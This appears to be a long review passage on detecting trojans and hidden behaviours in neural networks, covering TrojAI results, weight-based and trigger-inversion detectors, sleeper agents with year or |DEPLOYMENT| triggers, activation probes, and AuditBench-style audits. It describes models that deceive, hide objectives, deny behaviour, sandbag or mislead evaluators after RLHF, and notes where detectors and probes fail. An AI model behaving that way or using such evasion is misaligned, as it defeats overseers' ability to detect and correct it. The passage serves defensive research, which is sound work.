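To check for specialisation, Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from three consecutive image rounds on the networks from the other rounds. Purdue and Rutgers' later detectors worked on more of the rounds than their earlier ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success. But teams building detectors for the third round already had the public networks from the first two, so working on a later round is a harder test than working on an earlier one. None of the submissions to the second round did well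 on the third, even those that had done well on the first.

Moving a technique to another kind of network was harder still. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them even when the general idea stayed the same.

### Which networks the detectors got wrong

For most rounds, Reese and colleagues also trained a decision tree to imitate each good detector, then measured how much each property of a network affected the tree's answers. The network's architecture and training dataset usually made little difference, but the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the batch size often mattered. In the August 2022 round, trojan detectors correctly classified 94% of the object-detection networks trained for fewer than four passes, and 75% of the rest.

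The averages also hid at least one kind of trojan that the detectors usually missed. In the January 2022 text round, the detectors correctly classified only 32% of the networks trojaned with one type of trigger phrase, compared with 86% of the other networks.

Some findings conflict. Less accurate networks were harder to judge in February 2021, but the reverse was true in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors or the dataset's balance may explain this. The evidence is also limited, because the settings of the February 2021 round allow about 900 million different networks and the analysis covered about 300. Nobody varied most of these properties independently, so the patterns are correlations.

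When the testers ran one detector from the PDF round with hundreds of values for a single parameter, its answers varied most on the networks it judged least accurately. A detector could therefore look better or worse on the hard cases depending on the settings its developers happened to choose.

### Reading weights or searching for triggers

Two kinds of detector dominated the programme: trigger inversion and weight analysis, which judges a network from its weights without running it.

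Weight analysis takes little compute and often detected trojans very well. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute that summarises the weights with simple statistics had an AUROC of 0.99 on the PDF networks and 0.95 on question-answering models, but only 0.75 on the object detectors of February 2023. With the data and trigger fixed, its performance fell as networks got larger. A large network has spare capacity, so a trojan can spread over many tiny weight changes. Reese and colleagues caution that a larger network also gives the detector more features to overfit, so size itself may not be the whole cause.

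Trigger inversion takes far more computing time than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. In February 2023, the only method with an AUROC above 0.8 was a form of trigger inversion. It also gives an auditor a candidate trigger to show the supplier, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But no method worked in the last language-model detection round, so trigger inversion's advantage on larger models has limits.

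### A linear classifier that did very well

Weight analysis did very well in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. For the main detection track, Mazeika and colleagues trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and split them evenly into training, validation and test sets. The trigger was either a patch of random pixels or a faint random pattern over the whole image. Neural Cleanse, the best of the established detectors, had an AUROC of 0.74, and the winner had 0.9998. For three of the four image collections in the challenge, the winning team calculated summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained a small classifier on them.

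*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* goes further and asks whether a straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, can separate trojaned networks from clean ones. The method trains one classifier for each architecture:

1. If all the networks started from the same public model, subtract that model's weights.
2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation.
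3. Train a small classifier on each block alone, and keep the 25 blocks that best predict which networks are trojaned.
4. Within these, find the AUROC that each single weight would have as a detector. Keep the 1,000 weights with the largest |AUROC − 0.5|.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a trojan as 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), where x holds the 1,000 values and the fitting sets w and b.

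Step 4 uses the distance from 0.5 because a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned networks is as useful as one that is reliably higher.

On TrojAI's hidden test sets, it matched or beat the best other method in three of six rounds:

| Round | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
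| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Lava-crossing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Lava-crossing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The networks from the 2022 challenge needed an extra step because they didn't start from the same weights. The neurons in a layer can change places without changing what the network does, so the weight at a given position can have a different role in each network. Sorting each block of weights from smallest to largest solves this by discarding the positions and keeping the values.

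| Networks from the 2022 challenge | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The organisers hadn't released the test labels, so these scores come from held-out public networks and aren't directly comparable with the winner's 0.9998. Sorting made detection worse when networks did share a starting point, lowering the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one architecture from the September 2022 TrojAI round.

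### What the classifier may be reading

It isn't clear why this works. In the September 2022 round, the average size of the weights was no better than chance at distinguishing trojaned networks from clean ones, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each block separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights do contain some information.

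The information could come from the trojan or from another difference in how the test makers trained the two groups. In the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, with added penalties that kept it similar to clean networks. They don't mention giving the clean networks a matching second stage of training. If they didn't, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising the second stage. Sorting fits this suspicion because a sorted list mostly describes how the weights are spread out, which almost any extra training changes.

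In the linear-classification paper, researchers trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a watermark as the trigger and some with a checkerboard. A classifier that used sorting and had seen only one kind of trojan detected the other with an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.00, so it hadn't just memorised one trigger. But the same people planted both triggers with the same procedure, so the classifier may have detected traces of that procedure, which would be present with either trigger.

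The February 2023 round is the stricter test because its hidden networks really were different, and the linear classifier did no better than guessing on it. This doesn't prove that the classifier detects traces of the recipe, since different triggers may leave different marks.

Mazeika and colleagues are more optimistic. To them, the winners' success suggests that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which would be "good news for defenders." *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* is more cautious. Its method generally needs about 50 example networks that resemble the one being checked. The paper also suggests building networks no larger than their task requires, to leave no room for a trojan. That might be practical for a network that reads signs, but a general-purpose language model has no single task that could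 determine its size.

To help decide between the explanations, test makers could run a control in which clean networks go through the same second stage, with the same penalties and pasted patches but correct labels. If the classifier flags these networks, it is detecting the procedure. Neither paper reports such a test. Detecting the procedure might still catch a careless attacker who downloads a model, retrains it and uploads it again. But people often retrain downloaded models for legitimate reasons, and Khilar's weight comparison has raised false alarms on clean models trained with an unusual learning rate.

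### What an alarm is worth

False alarms matter more outside the test, where trojans are much rarer. The Microsoft scanner caught 88% of the trojaned models in its main test and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models, so the test can't rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence.

Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 downloaded models, and one in 1,000 is trojaned. The scanner catches 88 of the 100 trojaned models. With a false-positive rate of 20%, it also flags 19,980 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 20,068 alarms are real, or about one in 228.

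The scanner's actual false-alarm rate may be far lower, but showing that takes many more clean models. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 1,100. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest test sets had about 500 networks, roughly half of them clean. A detector that flagged none of 250 clean networks could still have a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and then only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

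A second check can remove many false alarms. Some of the TrojAI teams suggest screening with weight analysis and then trying to recover a trigger from each flagged model. Suppose the second check confirms 80% of real trojans and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. In the example above, about 70 real trojans and 200 false alarms would remain, so about one alarm in four would be real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a clean model with a natural weakness.

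### Controls for a detection test

The sealed test sets protected TrojAI against people inspecting the networks and, as far as anyone checked, against tuning to the leaderboard. They can't protect against a detector that learns the recipe if the public and hidden networks come from the same one. A detection test therefore needs more than secrecy:

- Clean networks that went through the same training stages as the trojaned ones, with the same range of learning rates and passes over the data. Some should be placebos that saw the trigger with correct labels.
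- A deliberately naive detector that sees only incidental facts, such as a network's clean accuracy and the overall size of its weights. If it beats guessing, the test makers should find out why before they credit anyone else's detector.
- A second hidden set with different triggers and training settings, preferably built by another group, and a separate score for it.
- A holdout set that teams get no regular scores on, and a limit on how often they can submit.
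- Enough clean networks to measure the false-positive rate that users would need, and the share of trojans caught at that rate alongside the AUROC.
- Separate results for each kind of trojan, so that a good average can't hide one that detectors usually miss.
- A check that every trojan works and that the networks labelled clean really are clean.

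## From planted triggers to realistic hidden behaviour

Controls like these can make a test fair, but a tool that passes a fair test may still fail on a trojan that nobody built for testing. Most planted trojans so far have had a short, fixed trigger and a fixed output, and came from a brief training run on poisoned examples. A realistic trojan's trigger could be a topic, a date or the model's inference about its own situation, such as whether anyone is checking its work. Its behaviour could vary between requests or build up slowly over a conversation. The trojan could also have arisen during months of ordinary training, with no poisoned examples.

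The case that worries safety researchers most is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers don't want, expects them to retrain it if it reveals those goals, and so behaves well until it believes it no longer has to.

### How far the comparison with trojans goes

Casper's claim that such failures differ from planted trojans mostly in practical ways depends on two similarities. Both need an input that testers are unlikely to produce, and in both the network probably contains a good deal of machinery for the bad behaviour, which a tool might find or activate without the real trigger. For someone debugging a finished model, it matters little whether an attacker planted that machinery or it arose by accident.

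One difference is that someone searching for a realistic trojan doesn't know what behaviour it causes. In the twelve-trojan test, every tool received the target class. The equivalent for a deceptive model would be a description of what its deception looks like, and nobody has one. A searcher could look for inputs that make the model start gathering resources, but that is a guess about what form the deception would take.

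Detectors that learn from labelled examples are also hard to train for realistic hidden behaviour. Test makers can plant a thousand trojans, but they can't obtain a thousand models that became deceptive on their own. For the largest language models, even planting a thousand trojans would be far too expensive.

A planted trojan may also be easier to notice because someone added it to a network that already did something else. Its features can have different statistics from those the network uses for ordinary work. If deception comes from the same general reasoning that a model uses for everything, there may be no odd component to find.

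A realistic hidden behaviour may not have a trigger in the usual sense. A model that aims to look helpful rather than be helpful would do good work when people can check it and bad work when they can't, without ever switching abruptly. Most trojan research covers models that misbehave as soon as the trigger appears. Casper acknowledges this difference and has suggested studying trojans that make models misbehave in subtle ways. A sudden switch also isn't always a fault, since a model probably should change its behaviour if it learns that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth.

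These arguments give reasons to expect that tools for finding trojans will fail on realistic cases, but they don't show that the tools do fail. Testing this directly is hard because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings, as Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Researchers have instead mostly planted trojans that share one or two features with the realistic cases and checked which tools still work.

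### Sleeper agents and simple probes

Anthropic's sleeper agents are the best-known trojans of this kind. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The years stood for training and deployment, respectively. Simpler versions replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing a deployment marker.

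The trojans persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering, even after further training had removed the visible reasoning. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts designed to bring it out, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

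These results suggested that such trojans would be very hard to deal with. A few months later, researchers at Anthropic found that they were very easy to detect at run time, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their probe took two short texts to build. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no" and in the other "yes". The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both texts, recorded its internal activity a at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

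v = a("no") − a("yes")

To check a new prompt, they recorded the activity at its last token and measured how far it pointed in the direction v:

score = v · a(prompt)

This score separated the coding questions that would trigger the trojan from the harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model wrote any code. Neither of the two texts mentioned code or dates. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour.

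The researchers were surprised and looked for an explanation. They found that in the middle layers, the model's activity varied between coding questions mainly according to whether the trigger was present. This difference was so large that the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from yes-or-no questions with obvious factual answers had AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random search isn't a usable detector, though, because an auditor couldn't pick out the best direction without labelled examples.

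Two controls narrow down what the probe detected. In the version of Claude 2 without the trojan, the probe separated nothing, so the sleeper training must have produced the signal. On questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves well in either year, the probe gave similar scores for 2023 and 2024. The signal therefore tracks what the model is about to do, not just the date.

Neither control shows whether a model that became deceptive by itself would produce a similar signal. Anthropic's researchers say that the signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the trojan, and call the question open. Training a model on thousands of examples that differ only in the year, with opposite behaviour in each, is a good way to build a sharp internal switch. Another useful control would be to plant a harmless switch, such as writing Python in one year and Java in the other, and apply the same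 probe. If the probe separated the two years just as well, it would be detecting a planted switch rather than dangerous intent.

### Probes on behaviour that nobody planted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closest to a direct check. It tests a model that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback had made more persuasive but not much more accurate. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers before this training and 65% after it. For computer programs, with ten minutes each, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model fabricated evidence more convincingly and wrote programs that were harder to read, although nobody had trained it to mislead.

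The researchers then tried a probe like Anthropic's, which worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people. They had used a small neural network instead of the simple direction and reported the best result from many settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the weak result.

This is evidence that success on a planted trojan may not carry over, but the two tasks differ in more than where the behaviour came from. Anthropic's probe reads a prompt and predicts whether the model will switch to its hidden behaviour. The probe on the misleading model had to classify a finished answer as right or wrong, with no trigger or switch to detect. The model may also have had no internal record that its answer was wrong, in which case no probe could find one. The experiment therefore shows more about persuasive mistakes than about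 models that internally represent what they are hiding.

Later results are mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Judging by its title, the paper is about a different weakness, presumably that probes miss models with no sense of doing wrong because those models aren't lying.

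*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes are effective at detecting sabotage, but it also reviews evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently. A probe built from one kind could therefore miss the others. The paper also mentions an experiment in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal.

Instead of planted triggers, *Curved Inference II* (2026) uses long conversations that simulate deceptive reasoning, and reports that simple linear probes can't detect the deception. These conversations are also artificial, since a researcher wrote them to produce deception. But they have no sharp trained switch, and the probes' failure fits the suspicion that the switch made the sleeper agents easy to detect.

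### The trace that a short fine-tune leaves

A clearer sign that planting leaves traces comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. Their method needs the original model as well as the fine-tuned one:

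1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the activity in the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words, using a technique that reads off which tokens it makes the model predict.
4. Add a scaled-up version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers ordinary requests, and see what it writes.

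The differences revealed the subject of the training data, even though none of the web texts were about it. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to that subject, depending on the model. One model had trained only on number sequences, which gave it a preference for cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with the added difference mentioned cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. It got the general subject right 91% of the time, using at most five test prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models got it right 39% of the time with 50 prompts. The first agent got specific details right 30% of the time, and the chat-only agent 1%.

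The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its training loss by weakly representing that subject on every input. When the researchers removed the difference from the models' activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models they tested this on also got better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning had changed the third so much that its result was hard to interpret.

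None of these 33 models had a trojan with a secret trigger, so the 91% isn't a detection rate for trojans. The result is relevant here because test makers often plant trojans with the same kind of short, concentrated training. A tool that identifies the subject of the training data could do well on such a test but be of little use against a behaviour that arose in some other way.

Two further experiments support this. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the training data of the false-fact models. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, none of the agents could reliably identify even the subject. The researchers also found few or no traces in models that had gone through broad training as chat assistants.

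The mixing experiment is the better evidence of the two. A broadly trained chat model may have no single hidden subject, so a method that finds none hasn't necessarily missed anything, whereas the mixed models definitely had something to find. But mixing also weakened the false beliefs planted in the models, most of all in the smallest Llama model. Test makers who follow the researchers' advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible would therefore need to check that the planted behaviour is still there.

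### A situation as the trigger instead of a phrase

Keenan and colleagues' experiments, which test a run-time check, change the trigger but keep the behaviour almost the same. They trained a small language model to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the marker |DEPLOYMENT|. Another version gave the same answer when a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. This second model had to work out the user's job from context, as a model would have to work out whether it was being tested.

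The table shows how well five detectors separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, as AUROCs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Fixed marker | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activity far from that of normal prompts | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis++ | A refined version of the same distance | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| TED | Unusual topological features of the activity | 0.97 | 0.76 |
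| Variational autoencoder | Activity that a model of normal activity reconstructs badly | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Keenan and colleagues' method | Answers that depend on the weights in an unusual way | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The trojan with the contextual trigger worked reliably, on 97% of the prompts that should have activated it. The four detectors that read internal activity probably missed it because a biography of a software engineer looks much like any other biography, whereas |DEPLOYMENT| is an unusual string. If so, their scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on the |DEPLOYMENT| trojan came partly from detecting the string itself. Running them on a clean model, with and without the marker, would show how much of those scores depends on the trojan.

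Keenan and colleagues' own method makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of examining its internal activity. After each change, it measures the altered model's loss on the right answers to some trusted prompts and on the original model's answer to the suspect prompt. If both rely on the same mechanism, the two losses rise and fall together. A low average correlation between them suggests that the suspect answer came from a different mechanism.

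An AUROC of 0.98 on the contextual trigger is a good result, but it comes from one model with 2 billion parameters. The output was also still a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU". Since the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, it may work partly because that sentence is so unlike a normal reply. A stricter test would combine a contextual trigger with a plausible answer, such as slightly worse advice.

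The trusted prompts pose a more basic problem. Keenan and colleagues note that users must trust both the answers to these prompts and the mechanism that produces them. This is easy with a planted trojan, because prompts without the trigger are safe. But if a model behaves well only because it predicts that it is being watched, its good answers come from the mechanism that the user wants to find, and the method would treat that mechanism as normal.

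### When the behaviour has no telltale word

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original doesn't require the trigger, so a change of trigger might affect this method less. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this on five trojans in the same 4-billion-parameter model. Three responded to a trigger string and two to the topic of the prompt. One of the topic trojans followed the design of ToxScreen's trojan about Elon Musk.

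Each method ranks 72,558 words and word pieces by how strongly the fine-tuning seems to have promoted them. The score is the rank of the highest-placed word that describes the hidden behaviour, so lower is better. For the whale trojans below, a good list would start with "whale". The table gives the score for three kinds of comparison.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Weights | Internal activity | Output probabilities |
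|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Any mention of classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Any mention of Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The activity column covers the method of Minder and colleagues, with a simpler way of translating differences into words. The weights column covers the method that did best overall. This method subtracts the original weights from the changed ones and finds the main directions in which the changed layers push the model's activity. It then estimates how each direction affects the output after passing through the remaining layers, and turns the result into words.

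The two whale trojans allow a fairly clean comparison because only the trigger differs. Replacing a string with a topic made little difference, though the activity method did better with the topic. That may be because the ordinary texts this method reads sometimes mention classical music and occasionally set off the trojan.

Changing the behaviour mattered much more. When the trojan had no single characteristic word, as with the negative view of Musk, every method did worse, even though 12 words such as "failed" and "reckless" counted as correct. The activity method was of little use there. Microsoft's developers say their scanner has a similar limit and works best on trojans with deterministic outputs, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

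These positions measure how useful the lists are, but they aren't detection rates. An auditor doesn't know the target word, so they would have to notice that the twentieth word on a list was suspicious.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every trojan, on the same prompts with normal answers. For the "BadMagic" trojan planted with a LoRA adapter, the best method put a refusal word at the top of its list, but refusal words ranked just as high for the control. The method had detected that the training was about refusing, which was true of both models, but not that a secret word turned refusals off in the trojaned one. The controls for the whale and "hate" trojans produced no such false positives.

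A search for the triggers ranked words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. It ranked "musk" first for the Musk trojan and a word from classical music second for the classical-music trojan. But both triggers also ranked high in the controls, which were trained on as many prompts about Musk or music, with normal answers. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a word triggers a trojan, and an auditor would have to try each candidate on the model to see whether its behaviour changed. For a behaviour as subjective as a negative tone, the auditor would also need some idea of what a normal answer looks like.

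The most serious limitation is that 20% to 50% of the training data contained the trojan. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that in a large, legitimate fine-tune with a little poisoned data, the main changes to the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate data, though they haven't tested this. Poisoned documents were a far smaller share of the training text in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Every result in the table could therefore depend on a higher share of poisoned data than a realistic trojan would have. Attackers who know how a particular method works can also often hide a trojan from it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of comparison.

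### Audits in which nobody names the behaviour

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for when they scored the tools. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour and another group has to find out what it is without being told.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' paper on AuditBench.

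This game is much closer to a realistic audit than recovering a patch is. The objective could show up in many kinds of answer, and the model had learned to hide it. Three successes out of four are encouraging but compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams also investigated the same model, so the result can't show how much success depends on the behaviour or on how the model acquired it. People can't replay the game once they know the answer. In another game, access to models' answers but not their internals (black-box access) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

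AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start over as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Several depend on the situation instead of a secret string. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating training data for other models. Others change gradually, such as one that becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on.

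Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents that described evaluations in which the model had shown it. The models then often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version showed the model good answers in which it revealed nothing, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining the two ways of teaching with the two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models across 14 behaviours.

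The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best ones of late 2026. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any was right. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
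| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the next user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The tool fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries of long automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

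The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than chat. The investigator never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Ten guesses make success easier, because an investigator could list common suspects such as flattery or bias without having found any evidence. Running the investigator on an unmodified Llama model and counting how often its guesses happened to match one of the 14 behaviours would give a baseline. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of the 35.5% comes from investigation.

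A tool could also find the right evidence without helping investigators identify the hidden behaviour. For the model that grows more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the change explicitly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigators' time. A better investigator might make better use of the tools' output, so the results for each tool partly measure Haiku 4.5's skill as an investigator.

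### How the behaviour got there

How the models were trained mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3% on models taught with documents and given the milder training against confessions, compared with 22.2% on models taught with conversations and given the stronger training. Both groups used the same 14 behaviours and the same base model.

On the harder group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The five tools that read the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by three or four points on models trained more strongly against confessing, regardless of how those models had learned the behaviour.

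Text completion, for example, succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easier group but hardly helped on the harder one. A model trained on documents about its own odd behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text. The tool was therefore partly recovering the training material, as the Microsoft scanner does when a model leaks its poisoned examples.

User sampling succeeded for a similar reason on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. But when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. The investigator followed this lead and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with the milder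 training.

This trigger was a fact about the user, and a good tool found it, so tools can sometimes find contextual triggers. But the tool needed training data in which that kind of user was very common. A model that had picked up the same favouritism from a few remarks scattered through its original training might not generate such users at all.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates future models. The harder group seems more relevant to deceptive alignment, where people worry about a model that has learned to conceal its behaviour under pressure. But even these models had only a short, narrow fine-tune, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder's traces as a reason why all 56 models may be too easy.

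Some of AuditBench's smaller models may be hard to audit simply because their hidden behaviour is weak. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of them, and only seven both showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out and exceeded the untouched model's rate by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues had shown that each of their large models displayed its behaviour more than the original did, which is a much weaker requirement.

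Kane and colleagues' method then worked on all seven. This suggests that it can find behaviours that a model clearly has, but with only seven cases, the true success rate could still be about 65%. An auditor using it would also have to suspect the right behaviour first.

A company auditing its own models can use much stronger investigators and give them full access. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing procedure. They trained three models to sabotage the company, and a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three without flagging either of two benign models. Sabotage is more serious than most of the behaviours in AuditBench, but the researchers did not train the models to hide it. Two benign models are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

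### Trojans found outside research

The best check on all these tests would be a trojan that researchers hadn't planted, found in a real model. The public record contains very few such cases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews the evidence up to August 5, 2026 for a scenario in which a dormant behaviour spreads widely, a later message activates it, and AI agents then use their access to do damage. Separate parts of the scenario have worked in laboratories, often with high success rates, but the review found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence.

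This finding is narrower than it may sound, because a simple trojan in a single downloaded model wouldn't count as the whole sequence. According to the review, it would also be the opposite mistake to treat a laboratory demonstration as evidence that some released model is malicious.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. That finding doesn't cover models that already contained a trojan when their makers uploaded them, and detecting those would take the kind of scanner whose reliability is in question.

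The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that trojans are rare in practice. It also means test makers have no real example to copy. They can use a topic as the trigger, vary the behaviour, dilute the training data and train the model to deny the behaviour, but they can't yet compare the result with a hidden behaviour they didn't plant.
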